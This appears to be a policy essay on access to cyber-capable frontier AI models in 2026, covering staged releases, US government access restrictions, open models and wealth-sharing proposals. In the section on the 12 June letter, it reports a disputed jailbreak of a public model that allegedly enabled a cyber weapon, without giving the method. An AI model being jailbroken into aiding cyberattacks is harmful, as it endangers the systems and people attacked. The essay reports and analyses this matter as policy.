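OpenAI has also tried to help defenders act on what they find. *Daybreak* describes a process that runs from listing an organisation's systems to proving that a fix has worked. In September, *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training, technical support and partnerships for essential services in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* offers $35 million in credits to organisations that help open-source maintainers secure their code.

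Credits may cost a company less to provide than these sums suggest, because the company sets their price. The training and technical support may help a small water company more than the credits would, since it might have no one who could use the model or install the fixes it suggested.

### From staff to the public

A company's own staff are its first trusted users. Anthropic began using an early version of Mythos to scan open-source software in February 2026, at least five weeks before it announced the model. Much of that software also supported Anthropic's own systems. By the launch, many partners had also been using Mythos for several weeks.

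Employees get this access because the company hired them. Anthropic publishes how many people a customer may put on a red team and what checks they must pass, but customers have no say over the equivalent rules for Anthropic's own staff. Starting inside the company helps security, since somebody has to test a model before anyone can know whether to restrict it. But staff can also use the period of internal access for the company's other purposes, including building the next model.

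Anthropic released Fable 5, the limited, safeguarded counterpart of Mythos 5, to the public nine weeks after the launch of Project Glasswing. A week earlier, on 2 June, it had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards good enough for a general release of Mythos-level skills. Anthropic's Dianne Penn told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative about what Fable 5 would answer. Anthropic could release the model sooner by accepting that its filters would also block some legitimate security work.

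By December 2026, anyone with a paid plan could use Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. Anthropic's public models could review code, patch known flaws and sort through security warnings, but users might need approval to test whether a flaw was exploitable. Researchers who passed the checks for Defense Access could use Mythos 5.2.

Open-source maintainers could also use Anthropic's scanner to get findings from its strongest models without access to the models themselves. They didn't choose the questions the models worked on, but they could ask for their own software to be scanned next.

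### What ends a head start

A company can keep its own model restricted for as long as it likes, but the restriction helps defenders only while attackers can't get an equally good model elsewhere. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that these companies could release them without safeguards. A competitor selling access to such a model could still add filters or ban customers later, but nobody could do so once the competitor published the weights.

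A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can try to make the release safer by leaving cyberattack material out of the training data. That may not help much if hacking depends largely on general programming skill. Anthropic attributed Mythos's hacking abilities to its coding and reasoning skills, which a company can't remove without ruining the product.

Leaving the material out would also make the model less useful to defenders, including those who rely on open models because no company has approved them. People with enough skill and computing power could add the material back by retraining the model, so the omission would hinder casual attackers more than governments or well-funded criminal groups.

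Estimates of how far open models lag behind closed ones give a rough idea of how long a head start lasts. Raschka's December figure for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days, and Mozilla's general estimate was about 4.4 months. On cybersecurity, Barry found that the best open model in the comparison, GLM 5.3, matched the scores of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

Counting from the launch of Mythos Preview on 7 April, defenders would have until about 9 July by Raschka's figure, mid-August by Mozilla's, and between early October and early November by Barry's. These dates are illustrative, since none of the three measured when an open model matched Mythos. Barry's range is probably the best guide because it concerns the relevant skill. It ends about a month before the earliest date by which Anthropic, in June, expected many competitors to catch up.

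Approved users can keep their lead even after an open model matches an older restricted one, because each new restricted model can give them another head start. OpenAI announced three specialised cyber models between June and early November, and Anthropic moved from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.2 within the year. Approved users may therefore stay ahead for years, even if any particular capability is restricted for only a few months.

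Giving approved users newer tools first is good for security as long as those users are defenders and act on what they find. It is less reassuring for people who want wide access as a check on powerful groups, because those without approval always have older tools.

### Whether a short lead is long enough

A three-month restriction can be long enough to deal with a single flaw. Anthropic reported in May that serious flaws found by Mythos took two weeks to patch on average. Researchers usually wait about 45 days after a patch before publishing the details, to give people time to install it, so the whole process takes about two months.

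There are too many flaws for small teams to fix quickly. Two volunteers who receive 50 reports can't fix them all in two weeks, whereas a large company can put more engineers on the work. Anthropic could make better use of a short lead by sending fewer and better reports, starting with flaws that are easy to exploit in widely used software. It already puts serious flaws first when it sends reports out for review, but Claude's inflated ratings are a poor guide to which flaws are serious.

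Even a slow start was arguably better than none. If Anthropic had released Mythos to everyone in April, maintainers would have faced the same backlog, and attackers would have had the model too. Defenders need extra time more than attackers do, because they have to find many flaws, patch them and persuade people to install the patches, while an attacker needs to find only one unfixed flaw.

The restriction also delayed defenders who weren't on the list. A hospital with its own programmers could have used Mythos to check its code and fixed the flaws it found without waiting for a volunteer. The 2,100 patches made with a public model suggest that such organisations might have fixed a lot. Nobody has measured how many capable defenders Anthropic left out, so it's unclear how far this loss offset the benefit of keeping the model from attackers.

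Shevlane anticipated the complaint that structured access gives developers too much power, and replied that wide distribution doesn't necessarily spread power either. For example, selling handcuffs to everyone mainly helps the police, who are allowed to use them, and an employee can't simply put the boss under AI surveillance. People who can download a model can use it as they like, but they gain no say over how others use it.

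His reply is a good argument against assuming that open models make people equal, but the handcuffs example is also an argument against company-run access. Big American technology companies, which already had large security teams and close ties to Anthropic, got Mythos first. Smaller organisations needed the help more but were less able to show that they deserved it.

Shevlane proposed that governments or independent bodies set the standards for access, or that a central organisation host many developers' models and decide consistently who could use them. Such a body could judge a foreign hospital's application without any interest in selling it a subscription. It would need enough technical staff and money to decide quickly, because waiting three months for approval could use up the whole head start.

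In April, Anthropic similarly wrote that an independent body might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term. Six months later, Anthropic was still choosing the users itself, and the US government joined the review only for the highest tier.

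## How the US government came to decide who gets new models

Until June 2026, American AI companies chose their own trusted users. That month the US government began to take part in those decisions. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that let developers choose to show officials their most capable models before release. Ten days later, his Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off every foreign user of its two newest models. By the end of the month, OpenAI was releasing a model only to customers the administration had approved.

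### A voluntary review

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* tells officials to devise a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, decides which models are good enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose "trusted partners", who will get the model early.

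Under the order's text, the period of up to 30 days comes before the developer releases the model to the trusted partners, and the public waits longer. News reports often describe it as a review before public release. Just Security, a journal of law and security, pointed out that the order doesn't define "trusted partner", sets no limit on how long the partners' early access lasts, and leaves open when and on what terms others get access.

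An executive order is an instruction from the president to officials, so it can't by itself force a company to hand over a model. This one also states that its section on new models does not authorize compulsory licensing. Trump had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

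### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, sent the company a letter. According to RUSI, he told Anthropic to stop all foreigners from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no way to check the nationality of so many users, so it turned both models off for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

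The dispute was about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Lawfare's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* summarises the government's account, in which a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak that would enable a cyber weapon. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

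Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford and a former head of security at Facebook, sided with Anthropic. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable and found no risks beyond those that other public models, including Chinese ones, already posed. Stamos works for an AI security company, and the government may have had evidence he hadn't seen. But the government published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outsiders had little to rely on besides his assessment.

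Lutnick's legal authority was also unclear. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that he most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that act, the Commerce Department can send a company a private letter telling it that it needs a licence for anything that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had regularly used such letters to control sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese buyers. It had never before used export controls to put an AI model off limits to every foreigner.

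Lawyers disagree about whether letting someone abroad use a model counts as an export, so it isn't settled that export law applies. When someone in Paris asks Claude a question, the answer crosses the border, but the model stays on a server that the company controls.

The shutdown was possible because Anthropic had kept Fable's weights on servers it controlled. Shevlane had recommended that developers do this so that they could cut off a user who did harm. A government that can give orders to the developer can also have users cut off, and in June the US government cut off everybody within a day. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights on 9 June, the letter would have achieved very little.

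### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

On 26 June the government let Anthropic return Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Fable 5, which Anthropic had presented as the safer of the two, stayed offline. Officials could trust a few vetted organisations with a dangerous model and still doubt the safeguards meant to restrain the general public.

OpenAI announced its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same day. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that only about 20 customers could use it and that OpenAI named none of them. Altman called the limit "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned to open the model to everyone.

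Accounts of the government's role differ slightly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reports that officials approved each customer. In its announcement, OpenAI described them only as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which could mean that officials merely received a list. But OpenAI also wrote that it was limiting the release at the government's request, and it's hard to imagine it keeping a customer that officials had objected to.

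No known export order covered Sol, and the government had not finished designing its voluntary reviews. OpenAI had judged that Sol did not cross the company's risk threshold, because the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks. OpenAI was ready to sell the model, and the government had no published rule for restricting it, but restricted it by asking OpenAI. The company had just seen what happened to Anthropic, which must have made the request hard to refuse.

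On 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. When the preview began, the public had already been without Fable 5 for two weeks, and O'Brien reports that Anthropic was still working with the government to bring it back. By December, anyone with a paid plan could use a newer version, Fable 5.2. Mythos 5 was never meant for the general public, and its users still needed approval.

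### What the White House denied

On 17 July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that officials were now deciding which companies could have the latest models. It cited two people familiar with the matter, as well as a White House official who denied that the government approves private companies' releases. In *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, Constantin (2026) took the report to mean that the partner lists for Project Glasswing and Daybreak needed government approval.

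Both statements could be narrowly true, since choosing a model's first users is different from approving its public release. After June, though, the denial is hard to accept in any wider sense, because Anthropic had needed permission to bring back Mythos 5 and OpenAI had waited for a go-ahead before launching GPT-5.6.

Still, CNBC's headline may overstate the government's control. By October, Anthropic was admitting security researchers under its own published requirements, and officials helped review applications only for the highest tier. The government seems to have focused on who got a new model first and on the most sensitive uses.

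### Rules that only some companies have read

The administration finished its framework for reviewing models in early August and decided not to publish it. The document wasn't classified, but an official said this didn't mean the White House would "broadcast" it to everyone, according to The Next Web. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft.

People briefed on the framework described it to Axios (*Scoop*, 2026). It covers closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either criterion. Various officials review the models, rather than a single office. During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment, employees have limited access to it, and the developer keeps detailed logs of who uses it.

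These last rules would reduce the head start that a company's own staff usually have, which few other restrictions address. They would also give the government's reviewers up to 30 days with a model that hardly anyone else could use. The NSA breaks into foreign computers as well as defending American ones, so a model that is good at hacking would be useful to it for more than testing. Just Security noted that the order doesn't settle what happens to the government's access after the 30 days.

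The framework leaves out open models and, by Axios' account, states that nothing in it should restrict them once they are released. That makes some sense, because nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded. But for the same reason, a check before release would be the last chance to catch a problem, and the review doesn't cover open models. Leaving them out also puts American companies with closed models at a disadvantage. A review that delayed a model's public release by the full 30 days would use up about a third of the 93-day lead that Raschka measured over the best open model.

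Fortune (2026) reported that smaller AI companies were unhappy about the framework's secrecy. In September a coalition of left- and right-wing groups asked the White House to publish it. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that secrecy favours the big companies that have read the framework, and notes that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A company that knows the rules can plan its next model around them, while a smaller competitor may learn of a rule only when an official objects.

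That month, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* said trusted-partner status might be "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". Companies probably wanted it for the same commercial reasons they had lobbied Anthropic for Mythos, but they had no published standard to meet. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed what outsiders didn't know about it, including which models it covered.

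### How to apply, and how to appeal

A researcher who wanted to use Mythos under Anthropic's October programme could send in a passport and expect a decision within about two days. The government offered would-be trusted partners nothing comparable. For Sol, OpenAI dealt with officials, and the June order likewise has developers and the government choose partners together. A hospital that wanted early access could ask the developer to nominate it, but it couldn't find out what it needed to prove to qualify.

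The person in charge also varied. Lutnick signed the letter to Anthropic, and Altman spoke to him about Sol two days before the preview. Under the order, the NSA's director decides which models it covers. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained on 26 June that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Even the administration, it said, didn't seem to know what would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

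Anyone refused had little recourse. The June order, as is routine for executive orders, creates no rights that a court could enforce against the government, so a company left off the list can't sue under it. The June letter may have been based on the 2018 export act, which exempts most decisions made under it from the law that people normally use to challenge federal agencies in court. Anthropic could still have argued that Lutnick had exceeded his powers or violated the Constitution.

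A lawsuit might not have helped much. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February 2026, and the company's challenge was still in court in late June, whereas Mythos 5 was offline for only two weeks. If courts take months and a model stays at the frontier for only a few months, a company will usually do better to negotiate, as Anthropic did, though negotiating works best for companies whose chief executives can reach a cabinet secretary directly.

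Some of these faults would be fairly easy to fix. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models cross it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the tests, and that the government's standards institute publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organisation does. The centres take no money from AI developers, but they work under contract to the Defense Department, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government.

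### National security, and who gets the favours

Officials have a reasonable case for being involved. Companies can't see the government's intelligence on foreign hackers, and they have a commercial interest in launching quickly. An elected government is also responsible for protecting people who never agreed to a company's safety rules. It may need to act fast, because if a jailbreak does turn a public model into a weapon, attackers could use it long before a court had heard the arguments.

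*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But it objects to a president holding this power without a statute, published rules or a way for courts to review decisions.

In the think tank's hypothetical example, the administration could decide that the Republican National Committee was a trusted partner and the Democratic National Committee was not, which would give one party better AI before an election. The administration could also hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. The article gives no evidence that either has happened. But the government doesn't publish its list or its reasons, so outsiders couldn't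 easily tell if either had.

Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bipartisan bill to regulate AI, made the same complaint. She said appointees in Washington were deciding "who's in and who's out", with no law, process or oversight.

Some observers suspected that the government was punishing Anthropic, with which it was already in dispute over military uses of AI. OpenAI, which was on better terms with the administration, also had to limit its release within two weeks. But OpenAI received a request before its launch, while Anthropic received an order that shut down a product people were already using. The government may have treated Anthropic differently out of hostility, or only because Fable 5 was already public when officials learned of the jailbreak.

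Sacks, who by June was co-leading Trump's council of science and technology advisers, blamed Anthropic for the scrutiny. He said on a podcast that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had come to Washington in April and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos". Sacks said Amodei had got everyone really worried, but granted that there was some truth in the warning.

Sacks is probably right that Anthropic drew the government's interest by saying publicly that its model was too dangerous to sell. But Anthropic had good reason to speak up. The UK AI Security Institute's tests confirmed that Mythos could carry out complicated attacks, and officials would otherwise have learned of such abilities later, perhaps from a victim. If warning the government leads to a ban, the next company may say less.

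OpenAI accepted the restriction on Sol but called the preview a temporary step and said that this kind of process shouldn't "become the long-term default." OpenAI has an interest in selling to as many people as possible. It had also told the public in April that it might have to trade some of their empowerment for resilience, but had not said who would decide when to do so. The administration made that decision for Sol, and OpenAI did not think the trade was necessary.

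Altman had also written that key decisions about AI should come from democratic processes, not just AI labs. An elected president's officials meet that standard better than a company does, at least for Americans. However, Congress never voted on this policy, and voters can judge it only if they know what it is.

### An accord and a draft bill

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that each company agreed to set up internal controls, have an independent auditor assess them, and form a board committee to read the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". According to its text, turning these steps into law may eventually make sense.

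In December the two sides agreed on deadlines for four central goals, according to a report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives 31 December as the date for hiring outside auditors, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. Auditors could usefully check what companies do with their own models, provided they have enough access and don't depend on the company's goodwill. But the steps described so far don't cover who may use a new model, so they leave the trusted-partner list unchanged.

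On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), under the bill the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a licence. The bill would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

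In June, Anthropic had to satisfy officials before it could restore its models. Under its bill, officials would have to convince a judge, with evidence that could stand up in court, before they could take a model away. This would make it much harder for a president to punish a company or favour its competitor.

The problem with the test is the word "imminent". The disputed jailbreak in Fable 5 would probably not have counted as imminent, and many people would be happy with that. But the danger from a model that slightly raised the chance of an engineered epidemic sometime in the next ten years might not count either. In the invented example with a billion users, good safeguards still left a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year, which would be a terrible risk to accept but not an imminent one. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress.

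As a compromise, the Center for American Progress suggests that Congress could let the president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the government disclosed the restriction, courts could review it and Congress could overrule it. Officials could then act on the day they learned of a jailbreak and defend the decision afterwards. The review would need to be quick, because one that took three months would come too late for most models.

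### Everyone who isn't American

The June letter applied to Anthropic, but the government could presumably use the same power over any AI company in the United States, including OpenAI, whose mission is to benefit all of humanity. About 96 per cent of humanity is not American. RUSI notes that Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos for organisations abroad on 2 June, the day Trump signed his order. Ten days later, the government withdrew permission for all foreigners to use Mythos's successor.

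The promise could survive such a ban in a weak form. When an American team uses Mythos to find a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, a hospital in Nairobi that installs the update is safer too. This is the oracle plan again, in which a few people use the AI and everyone shares the results. But the hospital couldn't use the model to check software it wrote itself. It would also have to accept whatever Americans chose to work on, under rules made by a government Kenyans can't vote out.

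Nationality is a crude test of who is dangerous. Limiting access to Americans would exclude most potential attackers, but so would a lottery that admitted the same number of people. The rule does better than a lottery only if foreigners are more likely than Americans to attack. That is plausible for hackers working for some foreign governments, but they are also among the people best able to fake an identity or steal an American's account. The Commerce Department's usual letters are much more precise because they name particular buyers.

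A government may fairly put its own citizens' safety first, but Americans rely on foreign suppliers and on open-source software that people all over the world maintain. Americans are less safe if those people can't use the best tools to find flaws. The ban also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, including any who worked on the safeguards in dispute.

Allies had little say. European leaders met Trump and the heads of AI companies at a G7 summit in France the following week, but RUSI reports that they did not discuss the directive. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported in August that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. The European Union's AI Act also gives officials the power to evaluate models, but companies and foreigners can read that law.

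Countries that fear losing access are looking for alternatives. RUSI describes a group of British companies that plans to design a "fully sovereign" frontier model, and a European proposal to build more of the computing infrastructure that such models need. Singapore's national AI programme builds on Qwen, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Huawei markets DeepSeek's models to customers in Africa and Latin America. Open models may be a few months behind the best American ones, but once a country has downloaded the weights, US officials can't cut off its access. Most of these efforts also have other causes, but the June letter gave every government outside the United States a new reason to pursue them.

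## Sharing income, computing power and decisions

Most countries will never build a frontier model, and hardly anyone will help run an AI company. People could still benefit from powerful AI if its owners had to share the income, or if everyone got enough computing power to use AI for their own purposes. But even together, these might not give people any influence over the owners' later decisions, including whether to keep sharing.

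### A promise made before the money arrives

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any extremely large profits. It defined a windfall as profits that no company could earn without a breakthrough in AI that transformed the economy. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and some of it would help repair damage done by the same AI, for instance by retraining people who had lost their jobs.

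The proposed scale works like an income tax, with higher rates on higher slices of profit. Its bands grow with the world economy, so inflation can't trigger it. The dollar figures below assume world output of $120 trillion a year, roughly the present level.

| Company's yearly profit, as a share of world output | In dollars today | Share of the profit in this band that the company gives away |
|---|---|---|
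| Up to 0.1% | Up to $120 billion | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Over 10% | Over $12 trillion | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues consider a company that makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when they expect world output to be $268 trillion. It would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 per cent of the next $2.4 trillion, and 20 per cent of the remaining $2.3 trillion. The total would be about $488 billion, just under a tenth of its profit. Ten billion people sharing it equally would get about $49 each.

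Companies with lower profits would owe an even smaller share. A company that earned $1 trillion this year, far more than any company ever has, would owe $8.8 billion, or about a dollar for each person in the world. OpenAI would owe nothing. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) links to a report that the company's annualised revenue was about $50 billion in November. Even if all of that were profit, it would be less than half the first threshold.

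The main attraction of the idea is its timing. A company that probably won't earn a windfall can promise part of it cheaply. O'Keefe and colleagues gave their imaginary company a 1 per cent chance of success and estimated the promise's expected cost in 2019 at about $649 million, some 60 per cent more than the largest corporate cash donor had given in 2015. (Discounting from 2060 at their rate of 10 per cent gives a figure closer to $1 billion, which is still small for a company with such prospects.)

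The timing also matters legally. American directors must act in their company's interests, but courts usually defer to their judgement about gifts and consider whether a decision was reasonable at the time. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to the stock options that Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg in 2005, when investors had recently valued the company at $100 million. The options eventually brought him more than $5.3 billion, which would have seemed absurdly high pay in 2005 if anyone had foreseen it.

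This argument gets weaker as success becomes more likely. If a company gave itself a one-in-five chance of earning the same windfall within ten years, the promise would cost it about $376 billion by the same method. The company would still keep nine-tenths of the windfall, but its directors could no longer call the promise a small gesture, and shareholders would have a good reason to oppose it.

A signed clause would be a contract, which a court could enforce if someone had the right to sue. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies would find loopholes or use accounting tricks, and they leave the design of monitoring and enforcement for later. The most obvious way for a company to avoid paying is to spend its income on more chips, which is legal and lowers its reported profit.

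A windfall clause needs the consent of a few companies rather than a political majority, and it can send money abroad. A US tax on OpenAI would mostly benefit Americans, even if the company had put people out of work in Manila. O'Keefe and colleagues still accept that taxation might be better overall, and would let a company deduct heavy taxes from what it owes under the clause.

### The OpenAI Foundation's stake

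OpenAI's old cap on investors' returns worked somewhat like a windfall clause. The company replaced it with ordinary shares in October 2025, by which time a windfall looked much more likely. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 per cent of the company, worth about $130 billion at the time. The Foundation also holds a warrant, which entitles it to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

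By the end of 2025 the shares and the warrant were worth about $167 billion, more than the assets of any other American charity. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the nonprofit began 2025 with about $14 million and gave away about $41 million that year. *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the Foundation approved another $1 billion in grants and paid out several hundred million in the eight months to December 2026.

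The Foundation held its shares for only the last two months of 2025, so it would be unfair to judge it by that year. But $1 billion is only 0.6 per cent of its $167 billion in assets. American law generally makes private foundations pay out about 5 per cent of their assets a year. The OpenAI Foundation isn't legally a private foundation, but at that rate it would pay out more than $8 billion a year. OpenAI announced in *Built to benefit everyone* that the Foundation would commit $25 billion, which would take about 17 years at the recent rate of approvals.

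Most of the Foundation's wealth is also in shares, which it would have to sell to spend the money. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* quotes Orson Aguilar, who leads a coalition of critics, asking whether the Foundation is a true foundation or "just a drawer on Sam Altman's desk". Even if it could sell everything at full price, $167 billion shared among 8.3 billion people would give each person a single payment of about $20. The Foundation can do more good by paying for research that helps everyone, but that wouldn't give people an income.

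Critics also doubt that 26 per cent of the company was a fair price for what the nonprofit gave up. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports Zvi Mowshowitz's argument that the nonprofit should have received more than half. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, object that no independent appraiser confirmed the price and warn that a court could order OpenAI to hand over more shares. But Delaware's attorney general did hire an investment bank to analyse the deal, and the Delaware Department of Justice names the bank in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). She didn't publish the bank's valuation, though, so the public can't check it.

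### What a court could enforce

The Foundation's power over the company has firmer legal backing than its charitable giving does. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, the Foundation appoints and removes the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of shares. Its safety committee can halt the release of a model even if the model passes the company's own risk tests. Besides its claim on the profits, the Foundation is entitled to whatever models, research and staff it reasonably needs from the company, free of charge, and its board has the last word on what is reasonable.

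Either side can take a dispute over these terms to a court in San Francisco, and neither can end the agreement alone, which makes it much stronger than a promise on a website. But no term requires the Foundation to give away a particular sum or to give to a particular group of people. The Foundation's own board may also decide to surrender the special shares. It would have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, which gives him time to go to court but not a veto.

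The two boards also have mostly the same members. At the restructuring, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. One more was due to leave the company's board within a year. OpenAI says this overlap avoids fragmented governance. It also means that most of the directors have duties to both the charity and the company when their interests conflict.

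Aguilar and Bracy point out that the Foundation could sell its 26 per cent and still control the board, because the special shares are separate from the ordinary ones. They present this as a risk to investors, but it has an advantage for everyone else, because the Foundation could turn its wealth into medicine or cash without giving up its authority over safety. The public would be worse off if the Foundation kept its ordinary shares and gave up the special ones, because it would then depend on the company's profits and have little power over how the company made them.

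### Making the public a shareholder

Governments could instead own part of the AI companies. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to impose a one-time 50 per cent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock (reported in PYMNTS's *Senate Bill Would Require AI Firms to Yield Half Ownership to Public* (2026)). A public fund run by a seven-member commission would hold the shares and make payments to Americans as the shares grew in value. Congress's research service noted that the government would also get votes and board seats, and that companies or shareholders could challenge the transfer as unconstitutional (reported in IANS's *US bill seeks 50 pc stake in AI companies* (2026)).

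OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund for every citizen, among other policy ideas. The company has reportedly offered the US government between 1 and 5 per cent of its equity to start such a fund (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government*).

Aguilar and Bracy write that OpenAI's valuation could be as high as $1 trillion when it sells shares to the public. At that price, a 5 per cent stake would be worth about $150 per American, and a fund that paid out 4 per cent a year would send each person $6 a year. A 50 per cent stake would be worth about $1,470 per American and pay $59 a year. Neither payment would replace a wage, though both would grow if the company did, and Sanders's fund would hold shares in several companies.

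A government's votes in an AI company may matter more than the money it receives. With half the votes, it could stop the company from doing something dangerous. But because it would share the profits of a company it regulates, it might become less willing to enforce a costly safety rule or tolerate free competing models. Zuckerman (2026), in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects this is part of the appeal for Anthropic and OpenAI, which may want protection from regulation and Chinese competition. By contrast, Wilkins and Tucker (2026), in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, think critics of government stakes overlook how such stakes could benefit civic life.

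### A slice of GPT-7

Altman has long been interested in giving people money, and he backed an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month. But on a podcast in 2024 he wondered whether the future might look more like "universal basic compute", in which everybody gets a share of the computing power that runs a future model such as GPT-7. According to TechSpot, he said people could use their share, resell it, or donate it to cancer research. In a February 2025 essay, he returned to the idea of a "compute budget" for everyone on Earth. He wrote that technology tends to improve health and prosperity, but that greater equality "does not seem technologically determined" (SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman pledges more openness as OpenAI works toward AGI* (2025)).

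A share of computing power has one clear advantage over money. If AI does most of the valuable work, computing power produces the wealth, and a fixed share of that power would grow with the total. A fixed payment in dollars might buy less and less of whatever the richest people were competing for.

The right to resell computing power is harder to judge. Someone who can't afford food is better off with computing power they can sell than with an allowance they can only use on chatbots. But if millions of poor people sell, the computing power ends up with whoever can pay most. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold them cheaply to buyers who went on to control the companies. Letting people sell one year's computing power, but never their right to future years', would prevent the worst of this concentration.

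Altman hasn't explained how any of it would work. In June 2026 he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made a related promise in *Built for broad benefit*. The third of their three goals for the company is to "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI". They write that people should be able to use AI "as much as they need", and that a few institutions should not control most of the capability or most of the gains. They give no date, price or amount.

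### What a personal AGI would cost

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, or $876,000 over a full year. Giving that much to each of the world's 8.3 billion people would cost about $7,300 trillion a year, roughly 60 times the world's annual output.

If the world instead spent 1 per cent of its output on this, the total would be $1.2 trillion a year, not far above the roughly $1 trillion that IANS says the world will invest in AI in 2026. Each person would get about $145 a year, or 40 cents a day. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra, 40 cents buys about 10,000 output tokens, enough for a few long answers but not for an agent that works all day.

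Most people don't need what an AI researcher needs, so it is worth trying smaller amounts.

| Yearly use per person | Cost per person at today's prices | Cost for everyone | How far prices must fall to fit 1% of world output |
|---|---|---|---|
| As much as OpenAI's median researcher | $876,000 | $7,300 trillion | About 6,000-fold |
| One hundredth of that | $8,760 | $73 trillion | About 60-fold |
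| One thousandth | $876 | $7.3 trillion | About 6-fold |
| A subscription at $20 a month | $240 | $2 trillion | About 1.7-fold |

A 6,000-fold fall in price is more plausible than it sounds. Altman claimed in his 2025 essay that the price of a given level of AI drops about tenfold a year. If that continued, everyone could have the supply a researcher has now in under four years. If prices only halved each year, it would take 12 to 13 years. List prices also include a profit margin, so the true cost is probably already lower.

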